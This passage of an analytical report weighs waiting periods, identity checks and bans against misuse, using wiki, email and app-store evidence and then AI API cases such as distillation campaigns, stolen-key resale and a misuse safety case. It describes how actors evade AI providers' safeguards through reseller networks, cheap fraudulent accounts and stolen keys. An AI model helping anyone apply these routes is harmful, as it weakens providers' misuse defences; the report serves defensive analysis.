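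The published results, in Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Banking Bad?* (2025), are more mixed. Banks responded to signs of risk linked to a customer's country, but only slightly, and the prospect of more revenue did not easily sway them. The revenue finding is better than in the earlier experiment, where money weakened the checks, but a small response to an obvious warning would still leave many openings for a criminal who kept trying.

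An AI company that sends every applicant through the same automated passport check may be more consistent than thousands of small firms answering emails. The employee who handles the application can't waive the check for a customer who offers to pay more. Other companies that sell access to the same models are more likely to be the weak point. If they can choose how carefully to check customers, a banned user can look for the one that checks least.

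## What happens when online platforms restrict new accounts?

Websites that restrict new accounts usually see much less spam and vandalism, but the harm to honest newcomers varies widely. English Wikipedia lost few, if any, new editors when it made them wait four days to publish an article. A group of smaller wikis lost about a third of their good edits just by requiring people to register.

Wikis are good places to measure the effects of restricting new accounts because every edit is public, so researchers can see both harmful and good-faith edits fall. A bank that adds a delay can count the fraud it still suffers, but it can't easily count the honest payments that customers gave up on.

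### Wikipedia's four-day wait

English Wikipedia has let only registered users create articles since December 2005. But registering is quick, and volunteers still had to deal with a stream of adverts, hoaxes and copied text from accounts only hours old. On 14 September 2017, Wikipedia began a six-month trial in which an account could publish a new article only once it was at least four days old and had made ten edits.

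Newer users who tried to create an article saw a page with a practice area, some suggested tasks and a form for writing a draft. Volunteers at a separate project, Articles for Creation, decided which drafts to publish. The rule required a waiting period and a little work, but people who had done neither could still submit drafts through this slower route.

Wikipedia's volunteers asked for this trial in 2011, but the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, refused. The foundation agreed in 2017 and hired a data analyst, Morten Warncke-Wang, to study the effects. Warncke-Wang's *Post-trial Research Report* compares the trial's first two months with the same months in earlier years and with forecasts based on past trends. The rule applied to every new account at once, so there was no control group.

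The foundation's research page, *Autoconfirmed article creation trial*, lists 22 predictions, and several of the more pessimistic ones were wrong. The share of new accounts that made any edits didn't change, though the team had expected it to fall because some people register only to write one article. Registrations held steady at about 5,000 a day, and newcomers made as many edits in their first month as before.

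Warncke-Wang measured retention as the share of new accounts that edited in both their first and fifth weeks. This share was 3.3% during the trial, compared with 2.8% in the same months of 2014 to 2016. The rise may have been unrelated to the rule, since retention had already been improving. Among people who started a draft, retention was 4.6%, down from 5.2% in earlier years. But that group now included people who would previously have published an article directly, and the difference disappeared once Warncke-Wang allowed for this.

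The trial also offers some evidence that few spammers simply waited out the restriction. Before it began, about a third of new accounts made an edit within 30 days, and about a tenth of those reached the threshold of four days and ten edits. That tenth did not grow during the trial, as it should have if many spammers had started making ten token edits and coming back later. Volunteers deleted 19.4% of the articles by accounts that had passed the threshold, which was more than in earlier years but in line with a rise that had begun months before the trial.

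Most people who would have posted an unwanted article apparently didn't think it was worth waiting four days and making ten edits. But two months is a short time for spammers to adapt, and a few professionals could have let their accounts age without noticeably changing these averages.

Article deletions fell significantly, mainly because the rule kept out the worst pages and left volunteers with fewer blatant cases to remove. Average quality stayed the same among articles that passed a basic filter for spam, vandalism and attacks.

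Some of the unwanted writing moved to drafts. Draft submissions rose to 137 a day, compared with about 54 expected from earlier years, and volunteers deleted more copied text and adverts from the drafts. Warncke-Wang could not tell how much bad material the rule had prevented and how much it had only diverted.

Reviewers' work also shifted from new articles to drafts. The volunteers who check new articles had a backlog of more than 14,000 when the trial began. That backlog shrank quickly in the first two weeks but was growing again by November, and most of the reduction came from a special effort in December and January. Meanwhile, the backlog of drafts grew faster than in any earlier period Warncke-Wang examined.

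Wikipedia's restriction on new accounts probably hurt honest newcomers. Only about 1.2% of pages that began as drafts were published, and other editors are less likely to help improve a draft than a published article. An experienced author from another language's Wikipedia also had to use the slower draft process. Before the trial, accounts too new to qualify had contributed an estimated 50 to 100 articles a day that survived. Wikipedia's overall growth did not measurably slow, but the report does not settle whether some subjects lost articles that nobody else would write.

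Wikipedia switched the rule off in March 2018, as planned. In *ACTRIAL wrap-up*, Kudpung (2018) reported that reviewers soon noticed a large increase in inappropriate pages. Kudpung supported the rule and gave no counts, but the reported return of the problem is some evidence that the rule had worked. In April, volunteers made the rule permanent with 88.8% support, according to Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost (2018).

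### What happens when wikis require an account?

Many wikis let people edit without registering. Asking them to create an account can change their behaviour a great deal, even though it takes only a username and a minute or two, with no waiting period or proof of identity.

*The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (Hill and Shaw, 2020) studied 136 wikis that had suddenly begun to require accounts. The wikis covered subjects such as video games and television shows, and all were hosted by Wikia, now Fandom. Hill and Shaw used data from the eight weeks before and after each change to estimate how much activity changed when the requirement began, allowing for each wiki's existing trend. They counted an edit as bad if another user later undid it completely.

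| Weekly activity in a typical wiki | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that someone later undid | 44 | 10 | −77% |
| Edits that nobody undid | 617 | 409 | −34% |
| Accounts making their first edit | 6.6 | 8.1 | +22% |

The requirement deterred a much larger share of bad edits than of good ones. But good edits were so much more common that the typical wiki lost about six of them for every bad edit it avoided. Even a quite accurate restriction can affect mostly honest people if they greatly outnumber the dishonest ones.

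People who already had accounts also made fewer lasting edits, by roughly the same proportion. They only had to log in, so the inconvenience hardly explains the drop. Hill and Shaw think edits from unregistered visitors, including poor ones, prompt regular members to return and improve the page.

The fall in good edits could be from 21% to 45%, and 50 of the 136 wikis appeared to gain them. The rise in new accounts depended heavily on a few large wikis. The administrators also chose when to make the change. If they tended to act during a burst of vandalism, some of the improvement would have happened anyway. Hill and Shaw found no sign of this bias but couldn't rule it out.

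Portuguese Wikipedia had better results when it banned unregistered editing in October 2020. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Impact report for Login Required Experiment on Portuguese Wikipedia* compares the next nine months with the same months a year earlier. The number of edits that users undid within 48 hours fell by 44–47%, and administrators blocked 76–86% fewer users. The number of edits, excluding bot edits, reversals and undone edits, was 1% lower than a year earlier in the first three months, then 2% and 6% higher in the next two three-month periods. The foundation concluded that the ban had done no significant harm.

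The two studies' findings differ partly because they measured different things. Bayer (2021), in *IP editors, inclusiveness and empathy, cyclones, and world heritage*, notes that the foundation used simpler statistics, mostly comparing monthly totals with the previous year's. Hill and Shaw's weekly method better isolates an immediate effect, but it would miss people who returned a few months later. Bayer adds that newly registered Wikipedia users get help that unregistered visitors don't, so asking people to register might benefit some of them.

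The foundation's yearly comparison could also hide a loss. Editing across all Wikipedias grew by 13.5% in the first three months of the ban. If Portuguese Wikipedia would otherwise have grown as fast, the ban reduced its good edits by about 13%. The foundation built a forecast to check for this and found no statistically clear loss. I would put little weight on either extreme, a 13% loss or no loss at all.

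 The true cost on Portuguese Wikipedia may lie somewhere between nothing and that 13%.

Hill and Shaw concluded that most communities should keep allowing unregistered editing, because undoing a bad edit is easier than writing a good one. They allowed an exception where each bad act is extremely damaging. Some misuse of AI would be that damaging, and a provider that feared it could reasonably accept deterring many more honest users for each misuser it stopped.

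### Email that has to be sent twice

Greylisting is a waiting period that lasts minutes. When a mail server receives a message from an unfamiliar sender, it replies with a temporary error that means "try again later". Ordinary mail software keeps the message and retries. The server accepts a retry that arrives after a set delay, often 300 seconds, and records the sender.

Greylisting dates from 2003. Spammers send much of their spam from botnets, networks of computers infected with malicious software, and greylisting works because many of these programs try each address once and move on. *Greylisting Still Works*, a mail administrator's blog post on CircleID, notes that spammers could learn to retry. A follow-up on CircleID reported that after nearly a decade of use, about two thirds of the unfamiliar addresses contacting the administrator's server still never retried successfully.

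Pagani, De Astis and colleagues, in *Measuring the Role of Greylisting and Nolisting in Fighting Spam*, tested the objection directly. They collected 11 samples of the malware that sent 93% of botnet spam in 2014, ran each in a sealed laboratory network, and checked whether its messages got past a protected server. They also tested nolisting, in which a domain lists a mail server that doesn't respond first and a working one second. Proper mail software tries the second server when the first doesn't answer.

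| Malware family | Share of botnet spam | Greylisting stopped it | Nolisting stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutwail | 46.9% | Yes | No |
| Kelihos | 36.3% | No | Yes |
| Darkmailer, two versions | 9.8% | Yes | No |

Twelve years after its invention, greylisting still stopped spam families responsible for about 43% of the world's spam. Spammers had only partly adapted, as each family could get past either greylisting or a second defence, but not both.

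The length of the delay made little difference. Pagani and colleagues tried delays of five seconds, five minutes and six hours. Cutwail and Darkmailer never delivered a message, while Kelihos got through every time. Kelihos waited at least 300 seconds before retrying, which matches the usual greylisting delay, and kept trying for more than six hours.

The longest delay, six hours, let Kelihos through but blocked two legitimate webmail services. Pagani and colleagues sent test messages from ten popular webmail services to a server with that delay. AOL stopped retrying after about half an hour, and the Chinese service QQ after less than three and a half hours. Mail administrators normally exempt large webmail services to avoid this problem. Even with a five-minute delay, only half of the greylisted messages that reached a university department in Milan arrived within ten minutes, though some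 of those were probably spam.

Pagani and colleagues therefore recommend a very short delay, which stops the programs that never retry. A longer one mostly adds inconvenience. One argument for a longer delay, which CircleID also mentions, is that a spammer may contact other servers in the meantime, get caught and end up on a shared blacklist before retrying. The researchers couldn't test this in the sealed laboratory, because the malware's activity there was hidden from outside blacklists.

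### Privileges that members earn

Some platforms require newcomers to participate, not just wait, before they get full access. On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, anyone can ask or answer a question, but other powers depend on points that members award each other. On the main sites, a member has traditionally needed 15 points to vote for a post, 50 to comment anywhere and 2,000 to edit other people's posts without review. A vote for an answer gives its author ten points, so a useful answer can unlock voting within minutes, while waiting alone unlocks none of these powers.

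Discourse, the software behind many forums, including OpenAI's developer forum, grants privileges based on reading as well as writing. By default, it limits how many links and images a new member can post and blocks private messages. Members leave this first level after opening five topics, reading 30 posts and spending ten minutes reading. The next level requires visits on 15 different days, some replies and at least one "like" from another member. A higher level depends on activity over the previous 100 days, and members can lose it if they stop taking part.

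These rules restrict what spammers most want to do, such as post links and message strangers, but let newcomers do much of what they came for. Getting votes or likes also takes some cooperation from other people, although fake accounts can vote for one another. The evidence for earned privileges is mainly this reasoning and the platforms' own experience. It is weaker than the evidence from the Wikipedia trial because it doesn't show how much spam the thresholds prevent or how many useful members they drive away.

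### Waiting rules for apps

Google requires developers with personal accounts opened after 13 November 2023 to test an app before they can publish it in the Google Play store. The developer must recruit at least 12 testers (originally 20) who stay enrolled for 14 days in a row, then apply to publish and answer questions about the test. Organisations are exempt, but they must show that they are registered businesses.

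When Google announced the 14-day rule, it said that apps whose developers used its testing tools got, on average, three times as many installs and three times as much use. This is weak evidence that testing improves quality, since serious developers are more likely both to test their apps and to make good ones. It also doesn't measure how many malicious apps the rule keeps out.

A malicious developer can also submit a harmless app, wait out the two-week test, and add the harmful code in a later update, a trick known as versioning. Recruiting 12 testers may be harder for a lone hobbyist than for a criminal group. Developers have responded by swapping tests with strangers or paying for testers. Older accounts are exempt from the rule, which gives criminals a reason to buy them.

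Google is introducing identity checks for Android developers who distribute apps outside its store. Under its plan, users who want to install an app from an unverified developer will have to change a setting, confirm that nobody is coaching them, restart the phone and wait a day. They will have to do this only once.

The one-day wait is meant to counter scams in which a caller frightens someone into installing a malicious app. Like the banks' holds on transfers, it gives the victim time to hang up and ask a friend. Google has said it found over 50 times more malware in apps from the internet than in its own store. That may justify some control on those apps, but it is not evidence that a one-day wait works.

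### Why an AI API is harder to protect

The best results above come from stopping people or programs that barely tried. Most people who wanted to post junk articles didn't return after four days, and Cutwail didn't return after five seconds. An AI provider can expect similar results with bored users and crude scripts that open accounts in bulk. A reseller or a state-backed team is more like Kelihos and will come back for as long as access is worth having.

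Spammers took years to adapt because they lost almost nothing by skipping a protected mailbox when they had millions of other addresses to try. Someone who wants the output of a particular AI model has far fewer substitutes, so they have more reason to learn the rules and wait.

Wikipedia's volunteers could also see what newcomers did while they waited. The newcomers' ten edits were public, and a suspicious pattern might lead to a block before the account published its first article. API requests are private, so normally only the provider and its automated filters can examine them.

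An activity requirement like Wikipedia's would also be easier to fake on an API, because a script can send ten harmless requests in a few seconds and no other customer would see that they are pointless. The requirement would be more useful if the provider compared early activity across accounts, since a hundred new accounts sending the same filler would be easier to spot than one.

Mistakes are also much easier to repair on a wiki than with an AI API. If ten bad edits a week get past the account requirement, volunteers can restore the pages with a few clicks. An API provider can ban a customer who has obtained instructions for making a poison, but it can't take the instructions back. The 77% fall in bad edits that Hill and Shaw found would be an excellent result against API spam, but the same reduction among people seeking one dangerous answer would still let almost a quarter of them get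 it.

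## How do determined actors obtain access anyway, and at what price?

Determined actors often get access through someone else. In the largest known operations, companies used resellers that run thousands of accounts, and other misusers have used keys stolen from paying customers. Getting a fake account past a text-message check typically costs less than 30 US cents, a tiny amount compared with the cost of heavy model use. The price is much higher when a check requires something scarce, such as an expensive SIM card or photo ID.

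### The distillation campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so the three companies could not have become eligible by waiting.

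According to Anthropic, the actors behind the distillation used commercial resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' requests. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Anthropic later made larger accusations against Alibaba. In a June letter to two US senators, it described 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). By September, the figure was more than 151 million for May to July (The Jerusalem Post, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*).

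| Accused company | When Anthropic disclosed it | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Part of the 24,000 total |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million | Part of the 24,000 total |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | June 2026 | 28.8 million | About 25,000 |
| Alibaba, May to July | September 2026 | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the daily peak |

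The two Alibaba figures overlap, so they can't be added together. The first averages 640,000 exchanges a day. If that rate held through May and early June, reaching 151 million would have required about 2.3 million a day from 6 June to the end of July. Either the traffic more than tripled around the time Anthropic complained to the senators, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

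Rate limits do little against someone with 25,000 accounts. Spread across that many, 28.8 million exchanges average 1,152 per account, or about 26 a day if every account lasted the full 45 days. A busy programmer could easily send more, and OpenAI's lowest paid tier now allows 5,000 requests a minute.

A spend cap might not have helped either. If, for illustration, each exchange cost five cents, the average account would have spent about $58 over the whole campaign, less than even the $100 a month that OpenAI used to allow new customers.

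By the summer peak, the operation was using each account much more heavily. About 3,500 accounts made nearly three million exchanges a day, which is roughly 860 each, or one every 100 seconds. At five cents an exchange, an account would reach a $100 cap on its third day. A low cap would have forced the operators to find many more accounts, as they had apparently done in the spring.

A delay for new accounts would not have kept these companies away from new models either. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Releasing the model to a small group first would have been a greater obstacle, because an established account would not have been enough to get access.

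After discovering the three campaigns, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it said people had exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts. Companies commonly offer such groups discounts or easier access based on their affiliation, so an impostor who passes the check gains more than an ordinary customer.

### How the accused and others responded

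Chinese commentators dispute Anthropic's account. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said distillation was common across the industry. Alibaba had not replied to their newspaper, the *Global Times*, by publication.

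Anthropic says distillation is often legitimate, but it objects to fake accounts, breaches of its terms and the copying of a competitor's model. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, found many observers unsympathetic, partly because authors had accused Anthropic of downloading their books without permission. Anthropic settled that case for $1.5 billion. When it accused the three Chinese companies in February, it had announced no lawsuits against them.

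Anthropic attributed the campaigns using technical evidence, such as internet addresses and request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Outsiders can't reproduce the account counts from this evidence.

The NSA, CISA and FBI later made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named the four companies above as well as StepFun and Z.AI, and said the campaigns had also targeted models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. This makes it less likely that Anthropic misread unusual traffic, though the US government is hardly neutral in a dispute with Chinese technology companies.

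The agencies advised AI companies to look for new accounts that immediately use as much as their limits allow. A reseller could respond by starting slowly, but then it would get less from each account before a ban.

### Did Anthropic's defences work?

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that distillers harvested around 90% to 99% less data under new methods. This is the largest published reduction in misuse by determined actors, but Anthropic achieved it mainly by restricting what an account could extract from the model.

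The distillers particularly wanted the reasoning that Claude produces before its final answer. 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, that Anthropic tested a model trained on Claude's full reasoning and it scored 80.4% on a coding test, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries. Withholding the reasoning therefore makes a successful campaign less valuable, but the copied model can still be quite good.

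Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. It sets tighter limits on accounts that repeatedly try to extract its models' reasoning, and since 24 September it has charged for some requests that its safeguards block. Anthropic says it turned away meaningful revenue from trillions of tokens. Distillers pay for access, so a provider that keeps them out loses that revenue, possibly to a competitor with weaker defences.

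One of the new defences depends on when a customer opened their account. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that accounts created on or after 31 August 2026 face stricter rules on how they handle records of Claude's reasoning. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse among them.

The concentration of misuse in new accounts is good evidence that account age can help a provider find misuse. It doesn't show that making accounts wait would reduce misuse, because bans may partly cause this concentration. A network that keeps losing accounts to bans will have many new ones.

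Unlike a waiting period, Anthropic's rule keeps an account opened in September under the stricter terms even after a year, so a reseller gains nothing by leaving it idle. But the rule initially made accounts opened before 31 August more valuable, because they were exempt on the models then available. With Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic applied the rule to every API account.

### What does a fake account cost?

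In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues tracked 27 merchants who sold fake Twitter accounts in bulk. Over ten months, the researchers bought more than 120,000 accounts from them, typically for a few cents each. In active months, these merchants registered 10% to 20% of all accounts that Twitter later flagged for spam.

The researchers used their purchases to train software that found several million more accounts from the same merchants, and Twitter disabled 95% of them. Of the accounts the researchers bought immediately afterwards, 90% were already suspended. Two weeks later, only 54% of a new batch were. Twitter had wiped out much of the merchants' stock, but by then some were producing working accounts again.

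For a second study, *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), Thomas and colleagues bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts over ten months. The phone check raised criminals' costs only by the price of a phone number, so when merchants found cheap supplies of numbers, account prices across the market fell by 30% to 40%. Prices stayed low until Google penalised the phone companies whose numbers were most often abused.

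The best source for recent prices is the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks what vendors charge to receive the text message that confirms a new account. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduced the index in December 2025. The underlying paper, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

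| Country of the phone number | Average price per verification, year to July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The Cambridge researchers attribute the high Japanese and Australian prices to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. Other differences between the countries may matter too, but a price almost 50 times the British one suggests that such requirements add a real cost to creating accounts in bulk.

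Prices also vary by platform. The global average price was $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.11 for LinkedIn and $0.12 for Amazon, but $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Telegram and WhatsApp users can see which country an account's phone number comes from, so someone who wants to pass for a local needs a local number.

The vendor with the lowest price per attempt may not have the lowest price per successful verification. When the Cambridge team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's service worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. If a buyer paid the American average of $0.26 for every attempt, including failures, each success would cost about $1.24 from the first vendor and $0.29 from the second. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial".

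At the average American price, phone verification for the Alibaba campaign's 25,000 accounts would cost $6,500. If each of the campaign's 28.8 million exchanges cost five cents, using the model would cost $1.44 million, so the phone checks would add less than half a percent to the bill.

This comparison is rough, because a text-message code doesn't supply a payment card and the published averages are not for AI companies. But it suggests how strong a check would have to be to matter financially. If every account needed a different person's passport, at an assumed $50 each, 25,000 accounts would cost $1.25 million, nearly as much as the usage itself.

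Tighter rules can shift supply without ending it. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, vendors had suspended verifications with Russian numbers by September 2025, but vendors based in Russia kept selling verifications with foreign numbers. One country's crackdown may therefore make little difference to an AI provider that accepts numbers from many countries. In April 2025, Britain passed a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards behind this trade. The Cambridge researchers say the index can track the law's effects once it is in force.

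### Using someone else's key

A thief with an established customer's API key skips any wait or identity check that the owner has already completed.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued over a business that used customers' exposed credentials to resell access to AI services. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says the group, which the company calls Storm-2139, accessed services including Microsoft's own Azure OpenAI Service and gave buyers instructions for producing forbidden material. According to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, the alleged output included sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

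Microsoft divides the network into people who built the tools, people who supplied them and people who used them. The suppliers often offered different levels of service at different prices. A tipster claimed in an email to Microsoft's lawyers that one of the group's services had more than 3,500 users and might be stealing millions from Azure. Microsoft published the email but did not confirm the numbers, and some of the people writing to its lawyers appeared to be group members trying to blame others.

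Most people who use a resale service don't need to be determined or skilled. A casual misuser who would never wait a week for an account can buy immediate access from someone who already has it. Resale can therefore defeat a waiting period even for the impatient people whom the wait is most likely to deter.

Microsoft first sued ten unidentified people and obtained a court order that let it seize a website central to the operation. The group's members then began to speculate about one another's names and pass on accusations. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it had identified two other people in the United States. Limits on new accounts did not help stop the group, though a spending limit on each stolen key could have reduced the key owner's losses.

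### Resellers, insiders and models without accounts

Resale also happens through businesses that look more ordinary than Storm-2139. The US agencies describe a grey market of "transfer stations", which pass requests from Chinese companies to American models. Some companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. The provider may see a customer who pays on time and whose use is heavy but plausible, while many people it has never checked are using the account.

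The same agencies say the routes distillers used included cloud companies and aggregators, which sell access to several developers' models. Some aggregators automatically remove information about the end user. If they also do little to check users themselves, the model's developer may have no way to tell a returning banned user from a new one.

When staff at an approved organisation misuse its access, the provider may learn of it only from unusual requests or a warning from the employer. If the organisation lets suppliers use its systems, the suppliers' staff could do the same. A waiting period doesn't help in either case, since the account is already approved.

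Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives limited evidence on the company's most powerful models. Only one of the misuse cases it describes, a case of distillation, involved Fable or Mythos-class models. Vetting may have helped keep misusers away from Mythos, but it can't explain the near-absence of cases on Fable, which was open to the public. Other possible explanations are better safeguards, the short time these models had been available, and misuse that Anthropic didn't notice.

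Some misusers can avoid providers altogether. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make it work, and anyone who downloads them can run a copy on their own or rented computers. There is no account to delay or ban, and no provider watches the requests. The US agencies say the models Moonshot distilled include gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, so OpenAI's account rules could not have kept Moonshot from using it.

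An open-weight model may be good enough for many kinds of misuse. Writing fake reviews or ordinary scam emails doesn't take the best model, so a strict waiting period at a leading provider will probably lead some of those users to download an open model instead. The waiting period matters more to someone who needs an ability that open models don't yet have.

Distillation may shorten that period. Lichtenberg notes that many Chinese laboratories release open models and are trying to close the gap with Western ones. Anthropic argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that if its developer publishes it, dangerous abilities can spread beyond any government's control. A company that gets past one provider's account checks could then give everyone else a substitute that needs no account. The danger would depend on which abilities the copy retains.

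### What do misuse cases reveal about waiting?

Published case reports seldom give the age of the misuser's accounts, so they can't show directly whether a waiting period would have helped, though the number of accounts is sometimes a clue. OpenAI's June 2025 threat report described a Russian-speaking malware developer who used each ChatGPT account for a single conversation, then abandoned it for a new one. A wait before each account became usable would have forced this person to prepare accounts in advance, but it would not have prevented the work if new accounts stayed cheap.

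A distiller can also send many prompts before anyone checks how many accounts are involved. In February 2026 Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at copying Gemini's reasoning. It said its systems recognised the attack as it happened and protected the reasoning. The pattern of requests was the useful signal, as it was when Anthropic found hundreds of coordinated accounts sending the same kinds of prompt.

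State-backed groups can do serious harm with much less volume. In November 2025 Anthropic described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them. A Russian espionage group in the September 2026 report targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries and embassies, according to The Pioneer's *Anthropic foils AI misuse for cyber, bio threats* (2026). Operations like these take planning, so a wait of a few days seems unlikely to stop them.

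Chinese military researchers also got access, despite Anthropic's ban on sales in their country. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reported that they had used Claude to write 16 tools for suppressing air defences, aimed at Taiwan.

Threat reports are likely to over-represent determined actors. Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel activity. Such reports also miss people who got bored during a waiting period and left, because they did nothing for a threat team to investigate.

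Suppose 1,000 people a month want to misuse a model and a waiting period makes 900 of them give up. The provider catches 20 of the remaining 100 and publishes the ten most interesting cases. The waiting period stopped 90% of would-be misusers, but a reader might conclude that waiting periods are useless because it failed in all ten published cases. Those cases could look much the same if the wait had stopped nobody.

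The reports also leave out misusers whom nobody caught, and these may be the most careful ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-generated content for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that there is still little systematic data on how common and severe the harm is. The published cases are strong evidence that determined actors can get access, but we can't use them to estimate what share of all misusers a waiting period deters.

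Account prices avoid part of this problem, since a check that makes accounts harder to produce should raise the price for everyone, including people who then decide not to buy. But demand also affects prices. The Cambridge researchers found that in the month before national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram accounts and 15% for WhatsApp accounts, probably because more people wanted them for political campaigns.

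An AI provider could learn a good deal by regularly buying accounts for its own service, as Thomas and colleagues did with Twitter's. If the price of a working account stayed at a few cents after the provider lengthened a waiting period, the wait would probably not be hindering the sellers. If the price rose sharply and stayed high for months, some buyers would presumably be giving up, though they would never appear in a threat report.

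## Do delays and identity checks make bans and monitoring work better?

How much a ban hinders a misuser depends on how hard it is to get another account. If a new account takes ten minutes and a few cents, bans become a routine expense, as they seem to have been for the distillers who replaced each account they lost. If it takes three days or another person's passport, a ban can delay the misuse or end it.

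Delays and identity checks at sign-up matter most when the provider monitors use. A misuser who is never caught signs up once, while one who returns after each of five bans signs up six times. The time lost to bans is roughly the number of bans multiplied by the time needed to replace an account. Misusers therefore lose little time if the provider bans nobody or if they can replace accounts instantly.

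### Measuring the time a ban costs

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure how much bans slow people down. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. This one concerns a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant would be dangerous without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues describe the tests such a developer should run, but do not run them on a real product.

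The developer first has experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a misuser would need. Paid testers then try to get the assistant to answer these requests, and earn more if they succeed. The testers can use the internet, other AI models and a cash budget, as a real novice could. The developer records how many answers each tester has obtained after each hour of trying.

Testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for weaknesses, so in this test the developer leaves the accounts open, tells testers when it would have banned them, and adds a penalty to their recorded time.

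The size of that penalty comes from a separate "ban evaluation", in which a second team tries to get around the identity checks and the developer estimates how much time a banned user would need to return. Each set of checks needs only one such evaluation. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, testing every safeguard at once is often impractical, so developers can test them separately and combine the results.

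The ban evaluation is weakest on illegal ways of regaining access, where banned users may be most resourceful. Testers can't legally use a stolen passport, so Clymer and colleagues would have experts estimate how long illegal methods would take. If those experts underestimate how easily a novice can buy a verified account, the developer will overestimate the value of its bans.

### From lost time to lower risk

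Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice needs 20 hours of effort to get a set of harmful answers and loses five accounts along the way. At four hours a day, the work takes five days. If replacing each account takes ten minutes, the bans add 50 minutes. If replacing each account takes three days, the bans add 15 days, for a total of 20.

Better detection would make little difference if banned users could replace their accounts in ten minutes. Doubling the number of bans from five to ten would then add only 50 minutes of delay, compared with 15 days if each replacement took three days.

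Whether 20 days is long enough to protect anyone depends on how long novices will keep trying. Clymer and colleagues use an "uplift model" to estimate how much more harm people could do with an assistant than without one. For the model, experts estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how much damage a success would do, how the chance of success rises with time, and how long novices will persist. The developer runs tests to measure how long safeguards delay them.

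The model assumes that safeguards delay a novice's progress without otherwise changing it. If someone needs *r* answers, would normally obtain *Q* a day, and loses *E* days to safeguards, then:

chance of success after (*r* ÷ *Q* + *E*) days with safeguards = chance of success after *r* ÷ *Q* days without them

Suppose the novice in this example needs 30 answers and can use one a day. The project takes 30 days without safeguards, 35 days if replacing a banned account takes ten minutes, and 50 days if it takes three days. A novice willing to spend 40 days would finish with ten-minute replacements but give up with three-day ones, even though the provider's ban policy is the same in both cases.

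The developer cares about novices as a group. Suppose 100 of them start this project in a year, it takes 90 days without AI, and everyone who persists long enough succeeds.

| Situation | Days needed | Novices who persist that long | Extra successes due to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 90 | 10 | – |
| Model without safeguards | 30 | 60 | 50 |
| Safeguards, ten-minute replacements | 35 | 55 | 45 |
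| Safeguards, three-day replacements | 50 | 35 | 25 |

If replacing a banned account takes ten minutes, almost all the improvement comes from the 20 hours of effort and almost none from the bans. If each replacement took 11 days, the project would take 90 days, the same as without AI, and using the model would no longer lead to any additional successes.

These totals assume that each day of waiting uses up a day of the novice's patience, but someone who can work on another part of the project during a wait may hardly mind it. The novice could also open five spare accounts at the start, so the waits would overlap and add at most three days in total instead of 15.

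OpenAI's current rule that each person can verify only one account would block that shortcut, unless the novice could use other people's identities. A waiting period therefore makes a ban a much bigger setback when the provider also checks identities.

### Where the model applies

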